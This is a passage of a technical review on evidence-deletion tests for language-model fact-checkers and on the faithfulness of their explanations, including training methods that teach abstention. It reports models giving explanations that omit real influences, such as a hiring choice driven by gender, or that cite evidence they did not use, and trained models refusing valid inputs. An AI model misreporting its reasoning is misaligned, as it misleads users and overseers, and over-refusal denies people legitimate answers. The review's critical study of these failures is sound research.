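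When ten judges from eight model families read identical packets, between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported or refuted claims ended as NEI, depending on the judge. Much of that range probably reflects different inclinations to abstain, but the abstentions also clustered on particular claims. At least seven of the ten judges ended at NEI on 26 claims, and none did on 76. The evidence for those 26 may have a gap that strict readers notice, or the claims may be hard for all the judges in the same way. The researchers did not check whether the packets in this comparison contained the complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been correct.

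### Controls for a removal test

Before attributing a changed verdict to a deletion, a researcher needs to know how often verdicts change without one. In the companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues sent the judge the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. At that rate, 200 deletions that had no effect would be followed by about 14 changed verdicts, though not all would change to NEI. Two other runs with 714 claims matched exactly, so the rate isn't constant and has to be measured on the same system and at about the same time as the deletions.

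The order of the evidence can also change the verdict. In the AVeriTeC study, Pavlíček and colleagues compared the 9B judge's single reading with a majority vote over five readings, each with the same passages in a different order. The vote changed whether the verdict was correct for 8% of the claims, and all five readings agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. Deleting a passage also moves the ones after it, so a removal test should average over several orders or keep the remaining passages in their original positions.

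Repeated runs can't show whether a model is reacting to shortened or damaged text. Testing for that requires neutral deletions, which remove a similar amount of text that has no bearing on the claim. For example, a researcher could add an unrelated sentence about another film to the Colombiana evidence, then compare deleting two words from that sentence with deleting "French action". The random masks in *One Fact, Many Places* served a similar purpose.

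Suppose a model has correctly labelled a set of claims, but switches to NEI in 4% of cases when asked again with nothing changed, in 7% after neutral deletions, and in 12% after deletions like "French action". If these effects add up, 4 points come from instability and 3 from shortening the text. The remaining 5 points depend on what was deleted, and only they could be evidence of reliance on irrelevant features.

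Even those 5 points could reflect a stricter standard. To test this with Colombiana, the researcher could leave out "French action" and state that only one film has that title. A strict reader would then have no reason to withhold the verdict, but a model that used "French" as a shortcut would still be missing that word. Researchers could also give annotators the same written standard as the model.

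The test should also include essential deletions, because F alone doesn't show whether the model is bad at telling essential deletions from irrelevant ones or just abstains readily. Researchers should report F and the rate for essential deletions separately for supported and refuted claims, because a prompt can set a higher standard for one label than for the other. If a program checks the model's answers, researchers should record the model's verdict before the program can change it.

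## When a kept answer shows that the stated reasons are unfaithful

The stronger conclusion of step 6, that a model's explanation is unfaithful, applies only to models that give reasons, and it depends on exactly what they write. Suppose a model with the complete Colombiana sentence answers REFUTES and adds, "The evidence gives 2011 and the claim gives 2001." A researcher deletes the year, and the model answers REFUTES again. The repeated answer doesn't contradict the explanation, because the model may have used the year while it was there and its memory afterwards. It would contradict the explanation "Without the year I couldn't have decided", which implies a different answer after the deletion. If the model still writes "The evidence gives 2011" after the year is deleted, its explanation cites evidence that it invented.

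Most explanations, like the first one, describe the evidence and leave the reader to infer that it affected the answer. Researchers usually test these explanations by erasing the cited words and checking whether the model becomes less sure of its answer.

### Deleting the cited words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons, defined two measures of this kind. Both apply to a rationale, which is the set of words that a model or a separate program picks out as the basis for a label. One measure deletes the rationale and the other deletes everything else:

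comprehensiveness = p(label | full input) − p(label | input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(label | full input) − p(label | rationale alone).

A high comprehensiveness score suggests the cited words influenced the label. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the cited words alone give the label almost its original probability.

The table gives invented probabilities of REFUTES for three models that check the Colombiana claim. Each model cites one occurrence of "2011". For the second model, another sentence in the evidence also gives the year.

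| | Reads the year, stated once | Reads the year, stated twice | Answers from memory, year stated once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full evidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cited "2011" deleted | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Only the cited "2011" kept | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DeYoung and colleagues take a low comprehensiveness score to suggest that the rationale did not influence the prediction. That is correct for the model that answers from memory, but not for the one that had a second copy of the year. Both models get the same score, although the first gave a false explanation and the second only left out a duplicate. If the second model had cited both copies, deleting them would have lowered the probability of its answer.

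The third model's good sufficiency score is also misleading. A model that remembers the film would be just as confident if it had cited "French action" and the researcher had kept only those words.

DeYoung and colleagues used the measures to compare ways of ranking input words by importance. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. The table shows the scores for a BERT-based classifier on FEVER. Attention weights control how strongly the model draws on each word. Gradients estimate how much a small change to a word would affect the output. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output.

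| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random order | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention weights did hardly better than a random order. They can still pick out words that people find convincing. On reports of clinical trials, they scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked, compared with 0.014 for a random order, but deleting the words they ranked highest left the model's confidence unchanged. (That model was also poor at the task, so it may have had little use for the right passages.)

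LIME's lead is less impressive than it looks, because LIME finds important words by altering the input, and the test also works by altering the input. The FEVER scores are limited too, because DeYoung and colleagues left out the claims labelled NEI (not enough info). The classifier had to choose between SUPPORTS and REFUTES even after the evidence was removed, so its confidence could stay high simply because it had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

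### Asking the model which words it needs

A language model can also name the important words itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this in a test that requires only the model's answers, not its probabilities. In one task, the model first labelled a film review as positive or negative. The researchers then asked it to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". They replaced those words with a redaction marker and asked for the label again. If the model could still classify the review, they counted its explanation as unfaithful.

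The researchers took two precautions that bear on step 3 of the argument. They explained the marker in the prompt and offered "unknown" as an answer, both before and after the redaction. They also ran the second classification in a new session, because a model that could see its own list of important words might work out which answer they expected.

In a second version of the test, the model itself redacted the text. In a third, it had to edit the text so that it would reverse its own answer. For example, a model that rejected a job applicant changed the applicant's degree from biology to computer science, and the researchers checked whether it would accept the new résumé.

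This design strengthens the first step of the argument because the model itself identifies the essential words, so keeping the label contradicts its earlier output. In the SufficientFacts experiment, annotators decided what was essential, and a model could have judged differently. However, the prompt here asked which words determine the sentiment of the review, which is a question about the text. A model could answer it by interpreting the review, without reference to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues also tried asking how "you" would classify the text, and this made little difference.

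The study tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all long superseded, on four tasks. No model or type of explanation passed consistently. The larger Llama 2 model reliably named the necessary words on an inference dataset and a set of very simple artificial stories, but not on film reviews, where Mistral was by far the best. When the models had to redact the reviews themselves, the larger Falcon model did best.

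Redundancy probably accounts for some of the failures. A question about one of the artificial stories depends on just two words, a person and a place, while a film review may express the same opinion in every sentence. If a model lists five of a review's ten complaints, it has correctly named words that influenced its answer, but it is wrong that they were necessary, because the other five still support the same label. Redundancy can't explain every failure, though, since Mistral's success on the same kind of review shows that a model could often find enough of the words.

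Passing can also be misleading, since a model might answer "unknown" because it sees redaction markers, regardless of which words they replace. Redacting the same number of other words instead would show how often that happens.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to do better on this test. They redacted each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. They used the word that caused the largest fall as the correct explanation in a training set. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained two Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations.

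After training on explanations, the models were better at naming a word in a short text that would change their sentiment label if redacted. The smaller model's success rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, and the larger model's rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across two models, three datasets and three types of explanation. Training on the correct labels without explanations mostly didn't raise them. Models trained on one type of explanation also improved at the others.

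A success rate of 30% may be close to the maximum. In a separate sample of the same texts, redacting the most influential word changed the smaller model's label in only 34.2% of cases, and the larger model's in 30.4%. For most texts, then, probably no single word would have passed the test, so the original 12% shouldn't be read as an unfaithfulness rate of 88%.

What the models learned is less clear. A person who has never used either model could guess that "hate" decides the label, and the models may also have just learned which words usually matter to a classifier. A model's explanations would show that it has learned something about itself only if they predicted its own behaviour better than they predicted another model's.

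*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to using such tests on self-explanations at all. Removing a comma can change a language model's output, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the deleted words. This is a serious problem when an explanation passes because the answer changed, but much less of one when it fails because the answer stayed the same, since instability makes a change more likely. The objection that a shortened text is unlike the model's normal input applies in both cases.

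### Omitted influences and false citations

An explanation can leave out something that affected the answer or cite something that didn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines these two faults by adding a factor to a prompt and recording whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor.

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
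| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor changes the decision | Faithful | Omitted influence |
| Factor doesn't change the decision | False citation | Faithful |

The method rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changes the decision. For the Colombiana claim, it would penalise a model for citing "2011" whenever its memory would have produced the same verdict, even if the model had read the year. Such training could teach a model to stop mentioning evidence it used.

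Matton and colleagues give an example of an omitted influence. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 26-year-old woman and a 54-year-old man. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' skills and ages but never their gender.

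Deleting cited words could not have exposed this. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, instead delete what an explanation does not cite. A model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question, identifies which ones the explanation cites, and rewrites the question without the others. The first model then answers the rewritten question in a fresh session, and the user receives only this second answer and its explanation. If the explanation of the nursing decision never mentioned gender, the rewritten question omits it and the model decides again without that information.

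Deleting the uncited parts leaves the same input that DeYoung and colleagues use to measure sufficiency, but here the deletion serves as a remedy. We would expect the model to keep its answer after this deletion if its explanation is faithful, whereas an answer kept after the cited parts are deleted suggests a false citation. If deleting the uncited parts changes the answer, that suggests the explanation left something out.

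Luo and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a user's remark that one option looks right. They selected questions on which the hint had changed the answer, 100 for one model and 86 for another. For each piece of information, they compared its effect on the answer with how often the explanation credited it. The correlation between the two rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. These gains are large, but the researchers had chosen questions with the fault that the method removes, and a hint is easy to cut from a question without damaging the rest.

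The method did less for questions that invite social stereotypes. One of them describes two women at a conference, one in a wheelchair and one with blonde hair, and asks which of them knew her material. The correlation was already 0.780 for Qwen3.5-9B and rose only to 0.786. It rose from 0.733 to 0.803 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The number of omitted influences fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different things in each run, so the deletions also differed.

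Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address false citations. It also can't remove an influence that isn't in the prompt. If a model answers the Colombiana claim from memory but cites "2011", the method deletes "French action" and leaves the year in place, and the model gives the same verdict with the same misleading reason. Sometimes it would be better to change the explanation. If an applicant's nursing licence had expired, and the model had taken this into account without mentioning it, deleting the fact would make the answer match the explanation but would also make the answer worse.

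A fairly direct way to look for both faults is to compare the explanations, as well as the answers, before and after a deletion. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this for a model that estimates the probability of future events from news articles. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning changed, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. Over 1,303 removals, the correlation was only 0.215. Removing an article often moved the forecast but barely changed the reasoning, or the reverse. The correlation may be low partly because the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing shared words and character sequences. This method counts rewording an unchanged argument as a large change and replacing "likely" with "unlikely" as a small one.

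### Wrong steps and right answers

Longer written reasoning contains many statements, and some can be false even when the final answer is right. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models answering questions from supplied texts. Human annotators judged 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

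"Unfaithful" has a different meaning in that figure from the one used so far. Pham and colleagues call a step faithful if the supplied text supports it or it follows logically from the text, and they distinguish this from whether the step reflects the model's actual process. Suppose a model is given the shortened Colombiana sentence and writes, "I remember that the film came out in 2011." The step is unfaithful in their sense because the text doesn't support it, but it may accurately describe where the answer came from. If the model is given the complete sentence and writes, "The evidence gives 2011," the step is faithful in their sense, even if the model answered from memory.

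The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models misreport their reasons. It also doesn't show how common unsupported steps are in correct answers generally, because the researchers chose reasoning on which three automatic judges had disagreed. But it does show that a right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were right.

A model can reach a right answer after a wrong step in different ways. The step may have been irrelevant, like a wrong date in an argument that depends only on places, in which case the remaining steps may be a fair account of how the model reached its answer. Or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Anyone who followed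 the written steps would get a different total, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

### Deleting a step is not deleting evidence

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by deleting the step and letting the model answer again. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* did this for 16 models, one sentence at a time. It calls the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". In a second test, the model received only one of its sentences, and "sufficiency" is how often it repeated its original answer. Unlike the measure in ERASER, sufficiency here is a rate of agreement, so a high value means that one step was enough. The table gives both as percentages for four of the models, on short film reviews and school mathematics problems.

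| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The study calls reasoning like GPT-5.4's on the reviews "decorative" and o4-mini's "genuine". The o4-mini result is hard to accept. The reviews have only two labels, so a model that answered at random would match its original answer about half the time. A match rate of 1.6% suggests that o4-mini usually returned something other than a label when it received a single sentence, and the same failure could explain why deleting a step so often "changed" its answer. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 0% on the reviews when told to answer without reasoning, which the study takes as proof that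 it needs its steps. But a model that couldn't judge the reviews should still score near 50% by guessing.

The low necessity scores don't have this problem, because the models gave readable answers that stayed the same. But unchanged answers don't prove that the steps were decorative. In mathematics, one step, such as a subtraction, rarely contains enough information to give the final result. If GPT-5.4 could recover its answer from a single step 80.3% of the time, it presumably still had the problem statement and solved the problem again. In that case, the test shows that the model can do without a written step, but not that it ignored the step the first time.

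One of the study's medical questions shows how deleting a reasoning step differs from deleting evidence. A 61-year-old man has a mottled skin rash and kidney failure two weeks after a heart procedure, and a blood test shows a raised count of one type of white cell. Claude Opus diagnoses cholesterol crystals in the bloodstream and mentions the blood count in one of its 11 steps. If that step is deleted, the model can still read the blood count in the question. The model might keep its diagnosis then but change it when the blood count is deleted from the question, which would mean that the diagnosis depended on the blood count but not on the step that mentions it.

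The reverse can also happen if a model given the shortened Colombiana sentence invents the year 2011 in its reasoning and uses it to refute the claim. Deleting the year from the evidence didn't change the answer, but deleting the step with the invented year might. So deleting evidence tests whether the answer depends on a fact in the input, while deleting a step tests whether it depends on a sentence the model wrote. Only the first test is directly relevant to step 6, because an explanation can correctly name a fact that influenced the answer even if writing it down had no effect.

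Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, combined the two approaches. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro write out their reasoning on 100 medical exam questions. Then, one step at a time, they redacted from the question what the reasoning had mentioned. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer. The researchers conclude that the stated steps often did not drive the answers. But a patient's history usually contains several signs of the same disease, and a good doctor would often reach the same diagnosis with one of them missing.

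They also report that redactions "improved predictions more often than" they harmed them, but by their own figures ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to about 90%, so redactions spoiled more answers than they corrected. The researchers compared the share of wrong answers that a redaction corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled. Because the model had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, a small share of the right answers can easily be more answers than a large share of the wrong ones.

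### When the second route is a good one

A model may also keep its answer because it has a second valid route to it, as in the cases of overdetermination. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* acknowledges this possibility but argues that each real line of reasoning would need to combine at least two observations. When any single sentence is enough to restore the answer, the paper considers simple pattern-matching more likely.

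That argument is too strict for easy questions. If a reviewer calls a film "very, very slow", that observation alone is enough to label the review negative, and so is a second observation about its weary tone. Both are good reasons for the label, even though neither is necessary.

A follow-up experiment in the study supports this reply. It used artificial reviews in which either a single cue gave the answer or two cues conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The table shows how often deleting a step changed the answer for three models whose steps had seemed decorative.

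| Model | One cue | Conflicting cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 30% |

The same models depended more on their written steps when no single observation was enough to determine the answer. Low necessity therefore depends partly on the question, not just on the model. But some of the increase may occur because a mixed review leaves a model close to undecided, so that almost any edit could change its answer.

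*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a design that avoids both this problem and the unusable answers that may have inflated o4-mini's score. It alters the model's internal record of a step so that a particular new answer should follow, and counts only changes to that answer. In the triangle problem, the sides are 5, 12 and 13 and the perimeter is 30. If the researcher changes the 13 to 14 and the model answers 31, it must have used that step, since disruption or guessing would be unlikely to produce exactly 31. This would be true even if the model had a second way of reaching 30, just as changing Colombiana's year to 2001 can reveal that a model used the year when deleting it would not.

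## Training models to notice missing evidence

Researchers can train a model to give up its label when essential evidence is missing by adding training examples labeled NEI (not enough information). Several groups have done this, and their models wrongly kept the original label much less often. The models may have learned to check whether the evidence is sufficient, or they may only have learned to recognize inputs that have had something removed.

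Instructing a model to abstain is often not enough. In *Load-Bearing Context*, researchers removed one necessary example from each puzzle and told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, but the models almost never abstained. According to *AbstentionBench*, the general training that turns a raw model into an assistant improves abstention on other kinds of unanswerable questions, but not on those with missing context.

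### Adding shortened evidence to the training data

Atanasova and colleagues built new training examples with the same deletions they had used for SufficientFacts. To make examples for BERT, they took a training claim with sufficient evidence, deleted a phrase or sentence from the evidence, and had RoBERTa and ALBERT classify the claim using what remained. If both predicted NEI, the researchers added the example to BERT's training data with that label (or NOT SUPPORTED for HoVer). They made examples for RoBERTa and ALBERT the same way, each time using the other two models' predictions. This required no new human labels, and the researchers trusted the predictions because annotators had nearly always agreed when the models unanimously predicted NEI.

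They also used distractors. For each claim, they searched the evidence's source document for another sentence that shared as many words as possible with the claim. The training examples for a claim like the one about Colombiana might look like this.

| Evidence | Training label |
| --- | --- |
| "Colombiana is a French action film from 1st October 2011" | REFUTES |
| The same sentence plus "Colombiana stars Zoe Saldana" | REFUTES |
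| "Colombiana is a French action film from 1st October" | NEI, if the other two models agree |
| "Colombiana stars Zoe Saldana" | NEI |

The simpler version of the method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds these examples to the ordinary training data. The contrastive version uses them to change how the model represents the evidence internally, as a list of numbers. It pulls the representation of the original item towards that of the item with the added distractor, and pushes it away from those of the two insufficient items. The loss for this is

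contrastive loss = −log σ(s⁺) − Σ log σ(1 − s⁻),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, s⁺ is the similarity between the original and the sufficient item, and s⁻ is its similarity to an insufficient one. The model minimises this together with its usual loss for wrong labels. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, but minimising that version would do the opposite of what the text describes.)

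The researchers define similarity as the cosine between two representations minus a constant, which they set to 1.5. With that setting, raising the cosine from 0 to 1 for a sufficient item lowers the loss by 0.73, while reducing it from 1 to 0 for an insufficient item lowers the loss by only 0.12. The contrastive version may therefore do little to train the model to separate sufficient from insufficient evidence.

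The table gives macro F1 on SufficientFacts.

| Dataset and model | Before | Contrastive | Augmented data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER, BERT | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| FEVER, ALBERT | 63.0 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| HoVer, BERT | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| HoVer, RoBERTa | 64.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| HoVer, ALBERT | 66.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| VitaminC, BERT | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |
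| VitaminC, RoBERTa | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| VitaminC, ALBERT | 66.6 | 68.1 | 75.1 |

Every score rose. The largest gain in the results table was 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer with the augmented data, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17.8 and its text 17.2. Scores on the ordinary tests rose by at most 2.6 points.

After training, the models gave a verdict from the claim alone for fewer than 1% of items. On HoVer, the figures had been 14% to 36%, and Atanasova and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely less on features of the claim. But all the new insufficient examples for HoVer were labelled NOT SUPPORTED, so the models may instead have learned to choose that label whenever they had little evidence.

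The voting procedure also limits what a model can learn. A shortened item becomes an NEI example only if two other models already label its evidence insufficient, so the method can't correct a mistake that those two share. One HoVer claim credits the Bragg–Gray cavity theory to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and an unnamed man who was knighted in 1920. The only remaining evidence is that William Henry Bragg was knighted in 1920. RoBERTa answered SUPPORTS before the training and after both versions of it.

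### Each document with and without its evidence

Deng and colleagues trained a language model to abstain after finding that models often kept their verdicts when the sentences they cited were gone. Their method, REAL, shows Llama-3.1-8B each FEVER training claim twice. With the complete document, the model should return the correct label and the numbers of the evidence sentences. With those sentences deleted, it should return NEI and cite nothing. The loss is the sum of two terms:

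loss = −log p(label, evidence | claim, full document) − log p(NEI, no evidence | claim, shortened document).

The second term penalises the model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is gone. If the annotators had overlooked a sentence that also settles the claim, this term would penalise a correct answer. To make that less likely, the researchers had three other language models search each document for evidence, and added the sentences that at least two chose.

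The table compares the original Llama model, a version fine-tuned only on complete documents, and the REAL version. "Kept" is the percentage of accuracy a model retained after the first deletion of its cited sentences, so lower is better. All the training claims came from FEVER.

| Dataset | Kept: original | Kept: standard | Kept: REAL | Accuracy with full document: original, standard, REAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
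| FEVER | 56 | 89 | 1 | 83, 96, 96 |
| SciFact | 52 | 90 | 8 | 83, 90, 89 |
| Climate-FEVER | 63 | 96 | 4 | 69, 84, 75 |
| Check-COVID | 55 | 91 | 7 | 83, 88, 89 |

Standard fine-tuning made the errors far more common. Deng and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge, since nothing in standard training stops a model from relying on it. But they also excluded every claim labelled NEI (not enough information), so the standard version was never trained to give that answer and probably learned not to use it. Facts memorized during fine-tuning are an unlikely explanation for the errors on SciFact, because training on claims from Wikipedia teaches a model little about research papers. A model can therefore keep its labels because its training never rewarded NEI, which is another reason to doubt that a kept label shows where a verdict came from.

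Adding shortened documents to REAL's training data lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on FEVER, 2.2 on Check-COVID, 1.7 on SciFact and 9.9 on Climate-FEVER, compared with a version that had the same improved annotations but no shortened documents. In many of the extra errors, the model probably answered NEI when the evidence was sufficient, since the shortened documents teach it to give that answer. Deng and colleagues write that REAL improves the use of evidence without sacrificing fact-checking performance, which is true compared with the original Llama, but the version without shortened documents is a fairer comparison.

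*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why this kind of training can make models abstain too often. When evidence is insufficient, a model can earn a reward fairly directly by abstaining, but when evidence is sufficient, it must both accept the evidence and answer correctly. The paper's remedy is to add irrelevant text to sufficient evidence and still reward the correct answer, which is similar to the use of distractors in 2022.

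REAL's almost perfect FEVER result is also a little suspicious. The model cited about 86% of the sentences annotators had marked as evidence, so some marked evidence remained after the first deletion, yet it kept only 1% of its accuracy. Perhaps the remaining sentences were rarely enough, or the model overlooked them both times. But it may also have learned to answer NEI whenever a document lacks the sentence that best matches the claim, even if other sentences support or refute the claim.

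### Teaching vision-language models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* starts from the question of why ordinary training allows mirages, in which a model answers from an image it never received. Training lowers a model's loss, which is the average of −log p(correct answer). The best model that ignores the image does worse than the best one that uses it by

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

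where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the question alone makes a yes/no answer 95% certain, and the image settles it. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.20 to the loss, compared with 0.69 when the question gives no clue. Training also normally includes no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with them.

The proposed method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that passes visual information to the language model, so that it can match a question to the right image. The second pairs each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The model should decline to answer unless it has the right image. The first stage alone made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse, raising its mirage rate from 0.450 to 0.726, so the improvement depends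 on the second.

The main test used 1,000 held-out questions, each with the same four kinds of image. Before training, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases with blank or wrong images. After training, the rate was between 2.9% and 18.1% across 15 training runs on ten models.

After training, the models also refused some valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs, compared with 2.6% before training. In one run, InternVL3-8B refused 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the lowest mirage rates tended to refuse the most valid images, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the models becoming more likely to refuse in general.

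The results by kind of image, averaged over the four Qwen runs in the table, allow a rough check. The table's last two columns use the signal detection measure of how well a model tells valid images from each kind of invalid one.

| Invalid image | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0.739 | 0.004 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
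| Wrong, different kind | 0.237 | 0.035 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, same kind | 0.375 | 0.244 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The model became far better at recognising blank images. For wrong images of the same kind, which it can detect only by looking at the content, its mirage rate fell, but its ability to tell wrong images from right ones apparently fell too. A greater readiness to decline could therefore account for the whole gain. These estimates are imprecise, partly because a model could also avoid a mirage by describing the wrong image instead of declining. Still, the average mirage rate doesn't show the large difference between detecting a blank image and checking that an image is the right one.

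### Checking the evidence or recognising the cut

When a test deletes evidence in ways similar to the training examples, a model that checks the evidence can get the same score as one that recognises when text has been removed. Three other tests should distinguish the two models.

| Held-out test | Model that checks the evidence | Model that recognises cut inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant deletion | Keeps its verdict | Often answers NEI |
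| Wrong but fluent evidence | Answers NEI | Often gives a verdict |
| New kind of essential deletion | Answers NEI | Often keeps its verdict |

Of the three training studies, only the one by Atanasova and colleagues included irrelevant deletions. In their training data, every item with a deletion was labeled NEI, so a model could have learned to reject all shortened evidence. The test set, SufficientFacts, consists entirely of shortened evidence, but in about a quarter of the items the remaining evidence is still sufficient. On the HoVer part, a model that rejected everything would have a macro F1 of about 44, while BERT reached 75 after training, so it had learned something better than rejecting all shortened evidence. However, the combined score doesn't show whether false insufficiency became more common, so a separate result for irrelevant deletions would be more useful.

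Deng and colleagues report no test with irrelevant deletions. They could delete sentences that the model didn't cite and check that it keeps its label and citations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* has no close equivalent, such as a test that hides an unimportant part of the background. It did include a blur test, in which refusals rose from 29% to 63% as the researchers blurred valid images. The training contained no blurred images, so the model may be sensitive to how much an image shows, or it may just treat any damage as a reason to decline.

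For the second test, Atanasova and colleagues paired each claim with evidence for another, similarly worded claim. After training, RoBERTa's rate of correct NEI answers rose from 81.9% to 94.7% on FEVER with the augmented data, and from 78.6% to 99.7% on HoVer with the contrastive version. The 21-point gain on HoVer is the largest in their table, although the paper's text mentions 27. Because NEI is always the correct answer in this test, a model can also improve its score by answering NEI more often. The training data also included isolated distractor sentences labelled NEI, which resemble the test evidence in being fluent, irrelevant text that shares words with the claim.

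One result suggests that training on augmented data did not teach ALBERT a general check for sufficient evidence. On VitaminC, the augmented data raised its score on deleted evidence from 66.6 to 75.1, but its rate of correct NEI answers to wrong evidence fell from 80.7% to 75.7%. We would expect a general check to improve both.

The image study tests new kinds of missing evidence most directly, because its researchers left some kinds of invalid image out when they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the mirage rates for each kind of test image.

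| Training images | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 |
| Valid only | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| Valid and blank | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Valid and wrong, same kind | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| All four kinds | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 |

After training on valid and blank images, the model declined every blank image but still answered about nine in ten questions when the image was the wrong one. It had learned to recognise blank images rather than to check whether an image supports an answer. Training on wrong images of the same kind carried over well to wrong images of a different kind, but the model still answered 62% of questions about blank images, which should be the easiest to reject. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also left the average mirage rate at 0.773.

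Changing the subject area caused much less trouble. When the researchers left one of ten subject areas, such as chest X-rays, out of training, the average mirage rate on the omitted areas was 0.090, compared with 0.085 for a model trained on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 0.380 to 0.052 without loss of accuracy, but the invalid images were again blank or mismatched. REAL also transferred well from Wikipedia claims to scientific ones, though both its training and its tests involved deleting whole sentences. This transfer is encouraging because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned from instruction examples generalised poorly to other domains.

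A useful new test would make the evidence vaguer instead of deleting it. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, with "not enough information" among the options. For 130 questions, they compared deleting every sentence that named the disease with replacing the disease's name with a broader family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often after the replacement than after the deletion. Explicitly telling them to abstain when the page named only a broad category didn't solve the problem.

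The result shows that deletion can be the easier case, but it doesn't show how REAL would perform, because these models had no special training in abstention. For the Colombiana claim, a researcher could replace "from 1st October 2011" with "from this century". The sentence would still be complete and relevant, but it would no longer show whether the film came out in 2001. A model that had learned only to look for gaps might miss the problem.

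### Changing the names without training

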